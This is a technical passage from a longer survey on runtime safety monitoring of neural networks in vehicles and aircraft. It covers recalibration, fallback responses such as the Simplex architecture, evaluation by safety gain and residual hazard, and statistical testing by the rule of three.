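An alarm about a single input requires an immediate response, but an alarm about the whole stream also requires finding the cause, which may be a new season or, in an example from Hodge and colleagues, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates more. They recommend writing an update strategy before deployment to define the immediate action, how to assess the impact and how to correct the cause.

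In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues advise logging every monitored input, intermediate result and output so that engineers can diagnose failures, including those the monitor missed. They also suggest recalibrating at set intervals as part of maintenance.

People then need to label a sample of the logged inputs. If they label only flagged inputs, they learn how many alarms were false but not how many faults the monitor accepted. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) therefore has people label every flagged input and a small random share of the accepted ones, and uses the results to adjust the threshold. (Its "false positives" are unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts.)

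This takes many labels when faults are rare. In the earlier example, the monitor accepted 94,915 inputs, including 10 faulty ones. Labelling 1% of the accepted inputs takes about 949 labels and has a 90% chance of finding none of the 10 faults. If it finds one, the estimate jumps to 100 missed faults. A reliable estimate needs either far more labels or a sample that favours inputs just below the threshold, corrected for overrepresenting them.

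*ASAT* (2025) extends this approach by updating the score as well as the threshold. It assumes that experts label correctly and that the stream does not change over time. If a change is detected, it suggests restarting the procedure.

Labels can also show whether the network's answers have become less reliable. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a cumulative sum to labelled outcomes to detect when a classifier's predicted probabilities no longer match how often it is right. This can detect a change in the correct answers even when the inputs look the same, but only after the labels arrive.

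The labels help engineers decide what to fix. If the network still answers correctly on the new inputs, they can add some of those inputs to the calibration set and recompute the threshold. If the network makes mistakes on inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD), they need to extend the training data and retrain. If the cause is a dirty lens, they should clean it and leave the calibration unchanged.

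Automatic recalibration can hide a fault. Suppose dirt reduces the sharpness of a camera's images by 5% each month, and the system recalibrates monthly on the images it has just received. After a year, the images have lost 46% of their sharpness, but each month's images looked normal compared with the previous month's. Engineers can prevent this by recalibrating only on inputs that someone has checked and continuing to compare new inputs with the original reference set.

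Retraining the network changes its features, so any score computed from them needs a new calibration even if the inputs have not changed. The calibration inputs must again be ones the network was not trained on. Otherwise their scores may be unusually low, which would make the threshold too strict and cause more false alarms than the limit allows.

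## Suppressing a flagged input and keeping the output safe

An alarm protects people only if the system acts on it. Kurd and Kelly's third criterion requires the system to suppress the faulty input, by anything from ignoring one thermometer to stopping a car. The table lists the possible responses from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Safe only if |
|---|---|
| Mask or down-weight one sensor | The monitor has identified the right sensor, and the others are enough for the task |
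| Replace its value | The other sensors still determine the missing value as they did in the training data |
| Hold the last good output | The true value cannot change by more than the tolerance during the hold |
| Widen the stated uncertainty | The rest of the system plans for the worst value in the range |
| Withhold the answer | The rest of the system treats a missing answer as "unknown", not as "nothing there" |
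| Switch to a fallback | The fallback can still recover and does not need the faulty input |
| Stop or hand over to a person | Stopping is safe at that place, or the person has time to take over |

The milder responses preserve more of the system's function but require more information about the fault. A monitor must identify the faulty sensor to mask it, but it can stop a car after detecting only that something is wrong. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) therefore advise that the response to an object of an unknown class should not depend on getting a better output from the network. Cleaning up the image would not help a network that was never trained on that class.

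### Down-weighting or replacing a sensor

A system that combines several sensors usually weights each by one divided by the variance of its noise. If two thermometers with a variance of 1 read 20 and 30 °C, the combined estimate is 25 °C. If the monitor flags the second one and the system raises its assumed variance to 100, the estimate becomes 20.1 °C. Flagging the wrong thermometer would give 29.9 °C. *Dependable Structural Health Monitoring Using Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) raises the variance of a flagged sensor in a Kalman filter, which then rebuilds the faulty signal from the other sensors and a model of the structure.

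A neural network with a fixed number of inputs can't skip one. Setting a missing temperature to zero gives the network a reading of 0 °C, which may be plausible but wrong. Developers can train the network with some inputs missing or supply a replacement value.

Mark Kramer's 1992 autoassociative network is an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer that produces replacements for faulty sensor readings. If ten sensors in a chemical plant depend on only three underlying quantities, a middle layer of three units can be enough. The narrow layer makes the network use the relations between sensors, so it can rebuild a faulty reading from the others. *Model-Based Sensor Validation for a Turbofan Engine Using Auto-Associative Neural Networks* uses the rebuilt values in place of failed ones in a simulated engine's feedback control.

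But the faulty reading also passes through the narrow layer, so it can distort the values rebuilt for good sensors. Suppose four thermometers measure air at 20 °C and one of them reads 28 °C. A network with one middle unit might store the average, 22 °C, and output it four times. The faulty thermometer's rebuilt value is then 2 degrees too high, and the three good thermometers seem to read 2 degrees too low. With a threshold of 1.5 degrees, the monitor would flag all four.

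Hallgrímsson, Niemann and Lind call this fault smearing. If a network averages a group of *N* sensors equally, an error of size *a* in one sensor shifts every rebuilt value by *a*/*N*. Using eight thermometers would halve the shift to 1 degree, but *Denoising autoencoder anomaly detection for correlated data* describes adding sensors as impractical and favors a model that tolerates errors in a minority of its inputs. Developers train such a model by corrupting some readings in each example and having the network output the clean values. The network can then learn something closer to the median, which is 20 °C here however wrong the fourth thermometer is. *A Denoising Based Autoassociative Model for Robust Sensor Monitoring* applies this kind of training to sensors in nuclear power plants.

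Another remedy is to search for the faulty sensor before replacing any readings. *Use of Autoassociative Neural Networks for Sensor Diagnostics* (Najafi, 2003) adds a second optimisation to Kramer's network to do this. One such search changes one reading at a time and checks how well the network reproduces the altered set of readings. In the example, changing the fourth reading to 20 °C lowers the squared reconstruction error from 48 to 0, while changing any other single reading cannot lower it below 42.7.

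Kramer (1992), in *Fault Detection & Diagnosis Using Neural Network Approaches*, describes a version based on probabilities. Given the readings *y*, it chooses the corrected values *x* that maximise

$$p_{\text{error}}(y-x)\; p_{\text{normal}}(x)$$

The first factor is the probability of the sensor errors that the correction implies, and the second is the probability of the corrected values in normal operation. Correcting all four thermometers to 22 °C implies that all four are wrong at once, which is much less likely than one being wrong by 8 degrees. Kramer tested the method on a distillation column by corrupting each of five temperature sensors in 100 examples, which gave 500 cases of a single sensor failing.

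The system can still identify the wrong sensor as faulty. This is worse than identifying none, because the system then replaces a good reading and keeps the bad one. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) changes the training to reduce smearing, and its method identifies the correct sensor in 83% of single-fault tests.

Kramer's correction also assumes that only the sensors can fail. If the fourth thermometer reads 28 °C because a fire has started beside it, the method will replace the reading with 20 °C and hide the fire. A system that corrects readings should therefore keep the originals and raise an alarm when a correction is large or persistent. It should also not treat a corrected value as independent confirmation of the sensors it was computed from.

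Developers can check in advance how large an input fault a system can tolerate after repair. *Safety and Robustness Verification of Autoencoder-Based Regression Models using the NNV Tool* (2022) proposes calculating the range of outputs that a repairing autoencoder can produce for a given fault, and using that range to find the largest fault that the controller receiving those outputs can handle.

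For images, Ferreira and colleagues list methods that remove haze, noise or water drops, or fill in damaged pixels from their surroundings. These can strengthen a faint outline but can't recover what the camera did not record. If dirt covers a pedestrian and the surrounding pixels show road, the filled-in patch will probably show road too. A second sensor is safer because it adds information.

### Holding, widening or withholding the output

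When the input can't be repaired, the system can briefly continue with its last good output. How long this is safe depends on how fast the true value can change. Suppose the last good image showed a car 40 m ahead, and the gap can shrink by at most 10 m per second. After *t* seconds, the gap may be 10*t* metres smaller than the held value. If the planner, which chooses the vehicle's movements, can work safely with an error of up to 5 m, the hold must end after 0.5 seconds. This time must be measured from the last image known to be good, not from the alarm, since several faulty frames may have come before the alarm.

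Widening the uncertainty makes the growing error explicit. After one second, the system would report that the gap is at least 30 m instead of exactly 40 m. This helps only if the planner uses the 30 m bound. A classifier can widen its answer by giving a broader class. Ferreira and colleagues suggest "vehicle" when a network can't distinguish a car from a truck, which is often specific enough for braking.

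A system can also withhold its answer. A language model that answers questions about boilers can decline a medical question with little harm. In a car, the planner must not treat a rejected image as an empty road, so the detector needs an output for "unknown" that differs from an empty list of objects. Withholding an answer also leaves the car without a new command, so another component has to supply one.

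### Switching while the fallback can still recover

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complex to verify, but a slow one has been proven correct. The system runs the fast program, allows it only to rearrange the items, and checks in one pass that they are in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

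A steering command is harder to check, because the right command is unknown. The Simplex design instead checks whether a simple, verified controller could still keep the system safe after the command takes effect. If it couldn't, the simple controller takes over from the complex one. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

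*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so a car's fallback might just pull over. The fallback must keep working when the complex part crashes. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated environments on one chip. They tested this on a rover and on a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, and report that the fallback helped prevent failures caused by the network.

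The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that waits until the safety rule is broken, or nearly broken, therefore switches too late.

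Suppose the fallback brakes at a constant rate *a*. From speed *v*, the vehicle needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If a time τ passes between the start of the fault and the start of braking, and the speed stays constant during that time, the distance *d* to the obstacle when the fault starts must satisfy

$$d \;\ge\; v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The delay τ includes the frames the monitor needs to reach a decision. Five frames at 10 per second take 0.5 seconds, during which an aircraft rolling down a runway at 70 m/s covers 35 m. If it can brake at 2.5 m/s², it needs another 980 m to stop, so at least 1,015 m of runway must remain when the fault starts.

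If the faulty network can also accelerate during the delay, the distance grows further. In general, the fallback must be able to recover from every state the system could reach during the delay, whatever the network commands. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates the region a vehicle could reach and switches to the safety controller if this region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach.

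A system can also simulate the fallback manoeuvre from its current state and check that it ends safely. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace verifying the fallback controller in advance, so the fallback can be a neural network too. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft despite occasional unsafe commands.

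These checks require the distance to the obstacle, which a blinded camera can no longer provide, so the vehicle must already have enough room to stop when the fault happens. If a car has a clear view of 60 m, can brake at 6 m/s² and has a delay of 0.5 seconds, the formula gives a maximum speed of 24 m/s. With a delay of one second, the maximum is 21.5 m/s. A slower monitor therefore lowers the maximum speed on every journey, even when the camera never fails. The calculation also assumes that nobody steps into the clear stretch after the camera fails.

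In the best-known success of this approach, the complex controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to compare the predicted path of its one recovery manoeuvre with a terrain map, so it did not need to detect that the pilot was unconscious.

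### Bounding the output

Limits on the output work even when no monitor notices the input fault. The simplest one clamps a command *u* to a permitted range:

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \max(u_{\min},\, \min(u_{\max},\, u))$$

Sha mentions a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but a maximum dose per hour limits the harm. Limiting how fast a command can change also helps against short faults. If the steering angle can change by at most 10 degrees per second, a fault that lasts 0.5 seconds can turn the wheels by at most 5 degrees.

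A fixed limit is a compromise, because the same command can be dangerous in one situation and necessary in another. Limiting automatic braking to 3 m/s² makes braking for a non-existent obstacle less dangerous. But a car at 20 m/s then needs 67 m to stop for a real obstacle, compared with 25 m at 8 m/s².

Limits that depend on the situation avoid some of this. With an obstacle at distance *d* and braking at rate *a*, the highest safe speed is $\sqrt{2ad}$, ignoring delays. At 50 m and 4 m/s², this is 20 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that pass on a controller's command when it is safe and otherwise replace it with the closest safe one. This changes the command more smoothly than a switch does, but takes more computation. The filter also needs a separate measurement of the distance, for example from radar, because the limit will be wrong if the distance comes from the faulty camera.

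Bounds work best on physical quantities such as speed, dose or force. When a network labels images, developers instead have to bound what the vehicle does with the label.

### When the response fails

A fallback often needs the same information as the network it replaces. Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple controller for a vision-based system is hard to design without machine learning to work out where things are. A fallback that follows lane markings is useless if fog blocks the view of the only camera. The fallback could steer from the car's last known position using wheel and inertial sensors, but a heading error of 1 degree puts the car 1.7 m off course after 100 m.

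A faulty navigation unit could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The system therefore does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed. This keeps it from causing a crash, but leaves the pilot without its protection.

Switching back too early can make the system alternate between controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can destabilise it. If a car brakes when the monitor's score exceeds 0.5 and accelerates when it doesn't, scores alternating between 0.49 and 0.51 would make it switch between braking and accelerating several times per second. As with the taxiing aircraft's heading alarm, engineers can set a lower threshold for switching back than for switching to the fallback, or require a minimum time in the fallback. In the original Simplex design, the simple controller kept control permanently once it took over, according to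 *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). The design proposed in that paper switches back and retrains the network to avoid the unsafe commands.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes returning control once the system is safe and stable. After an input fault, the monitor also has to confirm that the input has recovered, because a car that has stopped at the roadside is stable but its camera lens may still be fogged.

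Handing over to a person takes time. If a driver needs 5 seconds to understand the situation and take the wheel, the fallback has to keep a car moving at 30 m/s safe for 150 m. A driver who is tired, or has dealt with dozens of false alarms that day, may take longer or ignore the alarm. People may also switch the protection off. During the development of the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions.

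Stopping is not always safe either. Ferreira and colleagues note that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. A spacecraft's fallback might be to move to a safe orbit. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it might circle in a safe area instead. Circling uses fuel, so the aircraft must eventually land, and it still needs some working means of guidance to do that.

### Monitoring safety instead of unfamiliarity

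A system should not react to unfamiliar inputs that do no harm, because every unnecessary response carries a risk. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They changed gravity and the pole's length and mass, which made the cart's movements very unlike those in training. With many of these settings, the small network controlling the cart still kept the pole upright, so an OOD detector would have raised an alarm for no benefit.

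Their monitor instead predicts whether the system is about to break a stated safety rule. For a car, the rule is to stay more than a distance *c* from every obstacle. A second network uses the last five positions, speeds and headings to predict the next five. The safety margin ρ is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus *c*. If *c* is 0.3 m and the smallest predicted distance is 0.45 m, the margin is 0.15 m.

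This prediction can also be wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor raises an alarm whenever ρ is below an allowance *C*, based on recent prediction errors. It chooses *C* so that a share δ<sub>t</sub> of those errors exceeds it, and adjusts this share after each step:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + 0.005\,(0.1 - e_t)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Each such miss lowers the share by 0.0045, which makes the allowance larger, and each success raises the share by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so in the long run the allowance is too small 10% of the time, however much the inputs change.

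The monitor also collects cases with large prediction errors. Lin and colleagues use these cases to train additional predictors, and the monitor then selects the predictor that best fits the current movement.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated cars controlled by neural networks. A small car drove through corridors using 21 laser beams, and they removed five beams or added noise. A race car trained with one other vehicle on the track but faced up to five in testing. The table compares the prediction alone, the prediction with the allowance, and the full method with retraining. Recall is the share of rule violations the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The maximum warning time is five steps.

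| Situation | Method | Recall | Precision | Warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five beams missing | Prediction alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.9 |
| | With allowance | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.1 |
| | With retraining | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.8 |
| Strong noise | Prediction alone | 0.79 | 0.97 | 4.0 |
| | With allowance | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| | With retraining | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.9 |
| Five other vehicles | Prediction alone | 0.82 | 0.71 | 4.2 |
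| | With allowance | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.9 |
| | With retraining | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.9 |

The full method predicted at least 94% of violations in all three situations. With five beams missing, however, nearly all of the improvement came from retraining on movements recorded under that kind of fault. The results without retraining better indicate how the monitor would perform when a fault occurs for the first time, and without retraining it missed 44% of violations. With five other vehicles, about four in ten alarms were false even after retraining.

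The 10% guarantee is also only a long-run average. Over a run of 200 steps, the formula permits the allowance to be too small up to about 20% of the time. These misses can cluster where they are most dangerous. Lin and colleagues saw sudden drops in how often the rule held when the car reached difficult places such as sharp corners.

Most importantly, they assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car's state, the map and the obstacles. The missing beams affected the steering network but not the monitor. In a real car, both might depend on the same fogged camera, and the predicted margin would then be wrong. Predicting safety directly can avoid needless alarms about harmless unfamiliar inputs, but the sensors that supply the prediction still need their own checks. The warning must also come early enough for the fallback to recover, and five steps may or may not be enough,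 depending on the vehicle's speed and brakes.

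## Testing whether the monitor prevents harmful errors

A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still accept many of a network's errors, because AUROC usually measures how well the monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs. To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues asked how many errors a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would catch. They had put the test sets together themselves and knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate this detector by rejecting every OOD image and accepting every familiar one.

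The experiments used two networks for each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers). Each collection was paired with nine sets of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, giving 54 scenarios. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial changes. In the 18 scenarios with new classes, the perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share with the other two kinds of set, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

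A perfect OOD detector catches all errors on images of new classes but misses those on familiar images. A network with 93.7% accuracy on familiar images makes 630 errors on 10,000 of them, and 10,000 errors on 10,000 images of new classes. The detector catches 10,000 of these 10,630 errors, or 94%. But new classes are usually much rarer in operation. If they make up 1% of the inputs, the detector catches only 14% of the errors.

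Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether they counted the network's errors or OOD images. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the errors, but it had no such lead in detecting OOD images. The benefit of ReAct's clipping was also easier to see when they counted errors. They gave each monitor the threshold with the best F1 score, except the box monitor, which needs no threshold. A developer can only find that threshold with labelled examples of what the monitor should reject.

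The same experiments found an improvement that takes almost no extra work. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training examples, including those the network misclassifies (127 of 50,000 for one CIFAR-10 network). The misclassified examples are often the outliers that stretch a box. Leaving them out raised the box monitor's average recall, the share of the network's errors it caught, from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain was small but consistent across scenarios.

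### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The same four researchers proposed three measures that count errors and lost answers directly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define them for any system, but they are simplest when each input counts once:

- safety gain is the share of all inputs on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects;
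- residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts;
- availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor rejects.

Suppose a network is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and a monitor rejects 60 of those and 90 of the 900 the network gets right. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. The system accepts the remaining 850 inputs, and the network is wrong on 40 of them, or 4.7%.

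Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate, whatever the monitor does. The sum should therefore be the same for every monitor tested on the same network and images, which provides a quick check on published results.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway detector. Besides the approach cone and clear daylight, their operational design domain (ODD) requires a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway. Of the training images, 64% lay inside the cone. The team split these by runway, using 22 runways for training and 5 for validation, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have leaked information between the sets.

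The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed its box too inaccurately or drew an extra box. By this standard it was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (The true figure may be slightly higher, since each image shows one runway and the network's reported recall of 0.781 implies errors on at least 21.9%.)

Three monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor and the image-property monitor ran before the network, and a box monitor fitted to correct training detections checked each detection afterwards. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first three. "Random gain" is the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random.

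| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Random gain | Accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 | 17.7% |

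All three monitors together almost halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105. But the system then accepted only 59.2% of the images, and it was still wrong on 17.7% of those. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have given a safety gain of about 0.082, compared with the measured 0.097. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering less often. The monitors caught only about 32 more of the 447 errors than random rejection would have.

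The box monitor performed best, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have. The other two were barely better than chance. Adding them to the box monitor cut the share of accepted images from 89% to 59%, but lowered the error rate among accepted images only from 18.1% to 17.7%.

The gains of the individual monitors nearly add up when the monitors work together, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that they complement one another. This is weak evidence, because the gains of monitors that caught errors at random would also nearly add up. The three monitors caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors separately and 48% together. If each had caught its share at random, together they would have caught about 51%.

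The ODD monitor's rejections are easier to justify because the specification forbids using the network outside the cone, even when it would have been right. Within the cone, the network was wrong on 19.6% of the images. The other two monitors rejected about a quarter of these images and left an error rate of 17.7%, which is still far too high for landing an aircraft. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

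### What happened on corrupted images

They also altered the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. The table shows the image-property monitor's results for some of these corruptions.

| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% |
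| Light noise | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Under heavy noise, the monitor left no residual hazard, but only because it rejected every image. It also rejected almost every image under light noise, although the network was still right on 68% of them. In each row, the monitor rejected right and wrong answers at similar rates, so it was detecting altered images rather than errors. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected about as many images as it did when they were unaltered, although the network made almost twice as many errors.

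Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rates because such corruptions are rare. This is reasonable if the pilot has another way to land. But if noise affects the camera for a whole flight, the system is unavailable throughout.

The box monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it was needed most. It caught 6% of the errors but rejected 46% of the right answers. A likely reason is that it only examines detections, and there are none to examine when noise makes the network miss the runway completely.

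### Other comparisons with chance

Guerin and colleagues found a similar result in their classifier experiments. One monitor used features from a CIFAR-10 network and rejected 22.8% of a set of images with altered lighting. The network was wrong on 32.5% of the full set, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have produced a safety gain of 0.074, the same as the monitor's. A monitor based on an autoencoder rejected more images and gained 0.184, compared with about 0.158 for random rejection at the same rate.

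*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares four monitors with a random one. The four use weather, scene, time of day and image quality to predict whether a detector will miss an object in a street photograph. Salvi and colleagues conclude that two of these, a decision tree and a naive Bayes classifier, were only about as good as the random monitor. A small neural network did worse than chance, since 40% of the images it rejected contained an error, compared with 47% of all images.

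Their own monitor learned readable rules and rejected only 3% of the images. Of these, 55% contained an error, compared with 41% overall. The overall error rate differs between monitors, but it shouldn't, because safety gain and residual hazard should have the same sum for every monitor. In their results the sum varies from 0.40 to 0.47, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

Salvi and colleagues then counted only the errors that could cause a collision with a stopped car. By this measure, their monitor had a safety gain of zero. They emphasise its low availability cost of 0.03, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would have an availability cost of zero.

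### From single images to whole journeys

Counting images treats every error as equally harmful and ignores what the system does after an alarm. The general definitions avoid this. Let *R* be a safety score for everything that happens from one input to the end of the journey, with higher values for safer outcomes. Then

$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{with monitor}} - R_{\text{without}}\big]$$

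$$\text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{perfect network}} - R_{\text{with monitor}}\big]$$

Availability cost is the average loss in a separate score for how well the system carries out its task.

Guerin and colleagues used a driving simulator to compare the two ways of counting. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, glare, rain or some other fault disturbed the camera image. The monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or if detections changed implausibly between frames.

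| Counting | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor performed better on single frames than over whole runs. On single frames, it caught three-quarters of the errors and rejected few correct outputs. But about 8 of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without it, and it prevented only half of those accidents while cutting driving time by 80%. Driving time fell this much because the monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all frames, and a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

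The test had so few accidents that the share the monitor would prevent in the long run could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look more effective.

In a second example, a drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor checks each candidate zone again at higher resolution. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when each candidate was judged separately, but about a third when only the zone the drone finally chose was judged. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is, which may be above a road. Rejecting a good zone can therefore make the outcome worse, and the safety gain was negative in some cases.

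Tests on stored data can also overstate the safety of systems other than monitors. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and others in which simulations revealed safety violations that such tests had missed. Simulations are limited too, because real roads present situations that nobody programmed.

### A test procedure

Before testing, the developers should write down what the monitor has to achieve. Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate, instead of a phrase like "a robust detector".

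1. Hold out whole sites or conditions. Test images should come from runways, cities or hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data or the threshold. To estimate how the monitor handles unforeseen faults, developers can also leave out one kind of fault at a time, tune the monitor on the others, and test it on the missing one.
2. Include realistic faults. Ferreira and colleagues advise testing every threat that the safety analysis identifies, because a monitor's performance can differ between them. Tape on a real lens is a better test than blur added by software, since it affects the image in the same way as a real obstruction. Weak faults matter as much as strong ones, because they may mislead the network without alerting the monitor.
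3. Compare with random rejection. If the monitor rejects a share *q* of the inputs and the network's error rate is *e*, random rejection has an expected safety gain of *qe*. Developers should make this comparison separately for each condition. Otherwise a monitor that only recognises night images can appear to find errors simply because the network makes more of them at night.
4. Report each condition separately. As *Monitizer* (2024), a software tool for comparing monitors, points out, good performance on one kind of OOD input does not imply good performance on another.
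5. Run the complete system on the same scenarios with and without the monitor, and count accidents, near misses and lost operating time.

An average over conditions can be misleading unless developers weight it by how often each condition occurs in operation. On a test set of half clear images and half heavy-fog images, the image-property monitor in the runway study would reduce the residual hazard from 0.248 to 0.087. If only 5% of real approaches took place in heavy fog, the monitor would reduce it from 0.207 to 0.154, because most errors would then occur in clear weather.

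### The rule of three

Suppose a test finishes without a single harmful error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of this is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thus 30,000 independent cases without an error support an error rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients.

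The rule gives an upper bound on the underlying error rate, not on the number of future errors. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise using it to claim that a future sample will probably contain no more than three events. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, there would be about a 35% chance of more than three errors in the next 30,000 cases.

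To put an upper bound on the error rate among accepted inputs, testers can count only the inputs that the monitor accepts. If it rejects 41% of them, as in the runway study, testers need about 51,000 inputs to obtain 30,000 accepted ones. Someone also has to check the network's answer to every accepted input, since an unnoticed error would invalidate the result.

One error raises the number of cases needed from 30,000 to about 47,400, and two errors raise it to about 63,000. Developers will want to fix the fault and restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, who consider it more conservative to count the error and assume that the repair changed nothing. If the error occurs at case 10,000, restarting takes 30,000 more cases, while counting the error takes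 about 37,400 more. After a late error, restarting can take more cases than counting the error, so a cautious tester would choose whichever option requires more.

The test cases also have to be independent. The runway test set has about 28 images per runway. If errors on two images of the same runway have a correlation of 0.1, the 2,212 images provide about as much information on the average error rate as 600 independent ones. If the network were always right or always wrong on a given runway, the test would have only 79 independent cases, one per runway, and a result with no errors would support an error rate below 3.8%.

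Researchers disagree about how much small correlations between tests matter. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, believe the effect is negligible when failures are absent or rare, but call for further study. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that in the worst case, ignoring even the slightest correlation can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, and develops a method that allows for it. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also uses conservative methods, with fatal events per mile in autonomous vehicles as an example. It is safer to follow Salako for video and repeated visits to the same sites, where correlations are obvious.

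Evidence from development can reduce the number of test cases needed. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only part of what they believe and the calculation assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose they are 90% confident, before testing, that the error rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and want 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. They then need about 8,300 test cases without an error. With an initial confidence of 50%, they need about 32,700, and with 10%, about 57,100. To rely on this saving, assessors must therefore justify their initial confidence, which is hard to do for a network.

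### Putting the evidence into a safety case

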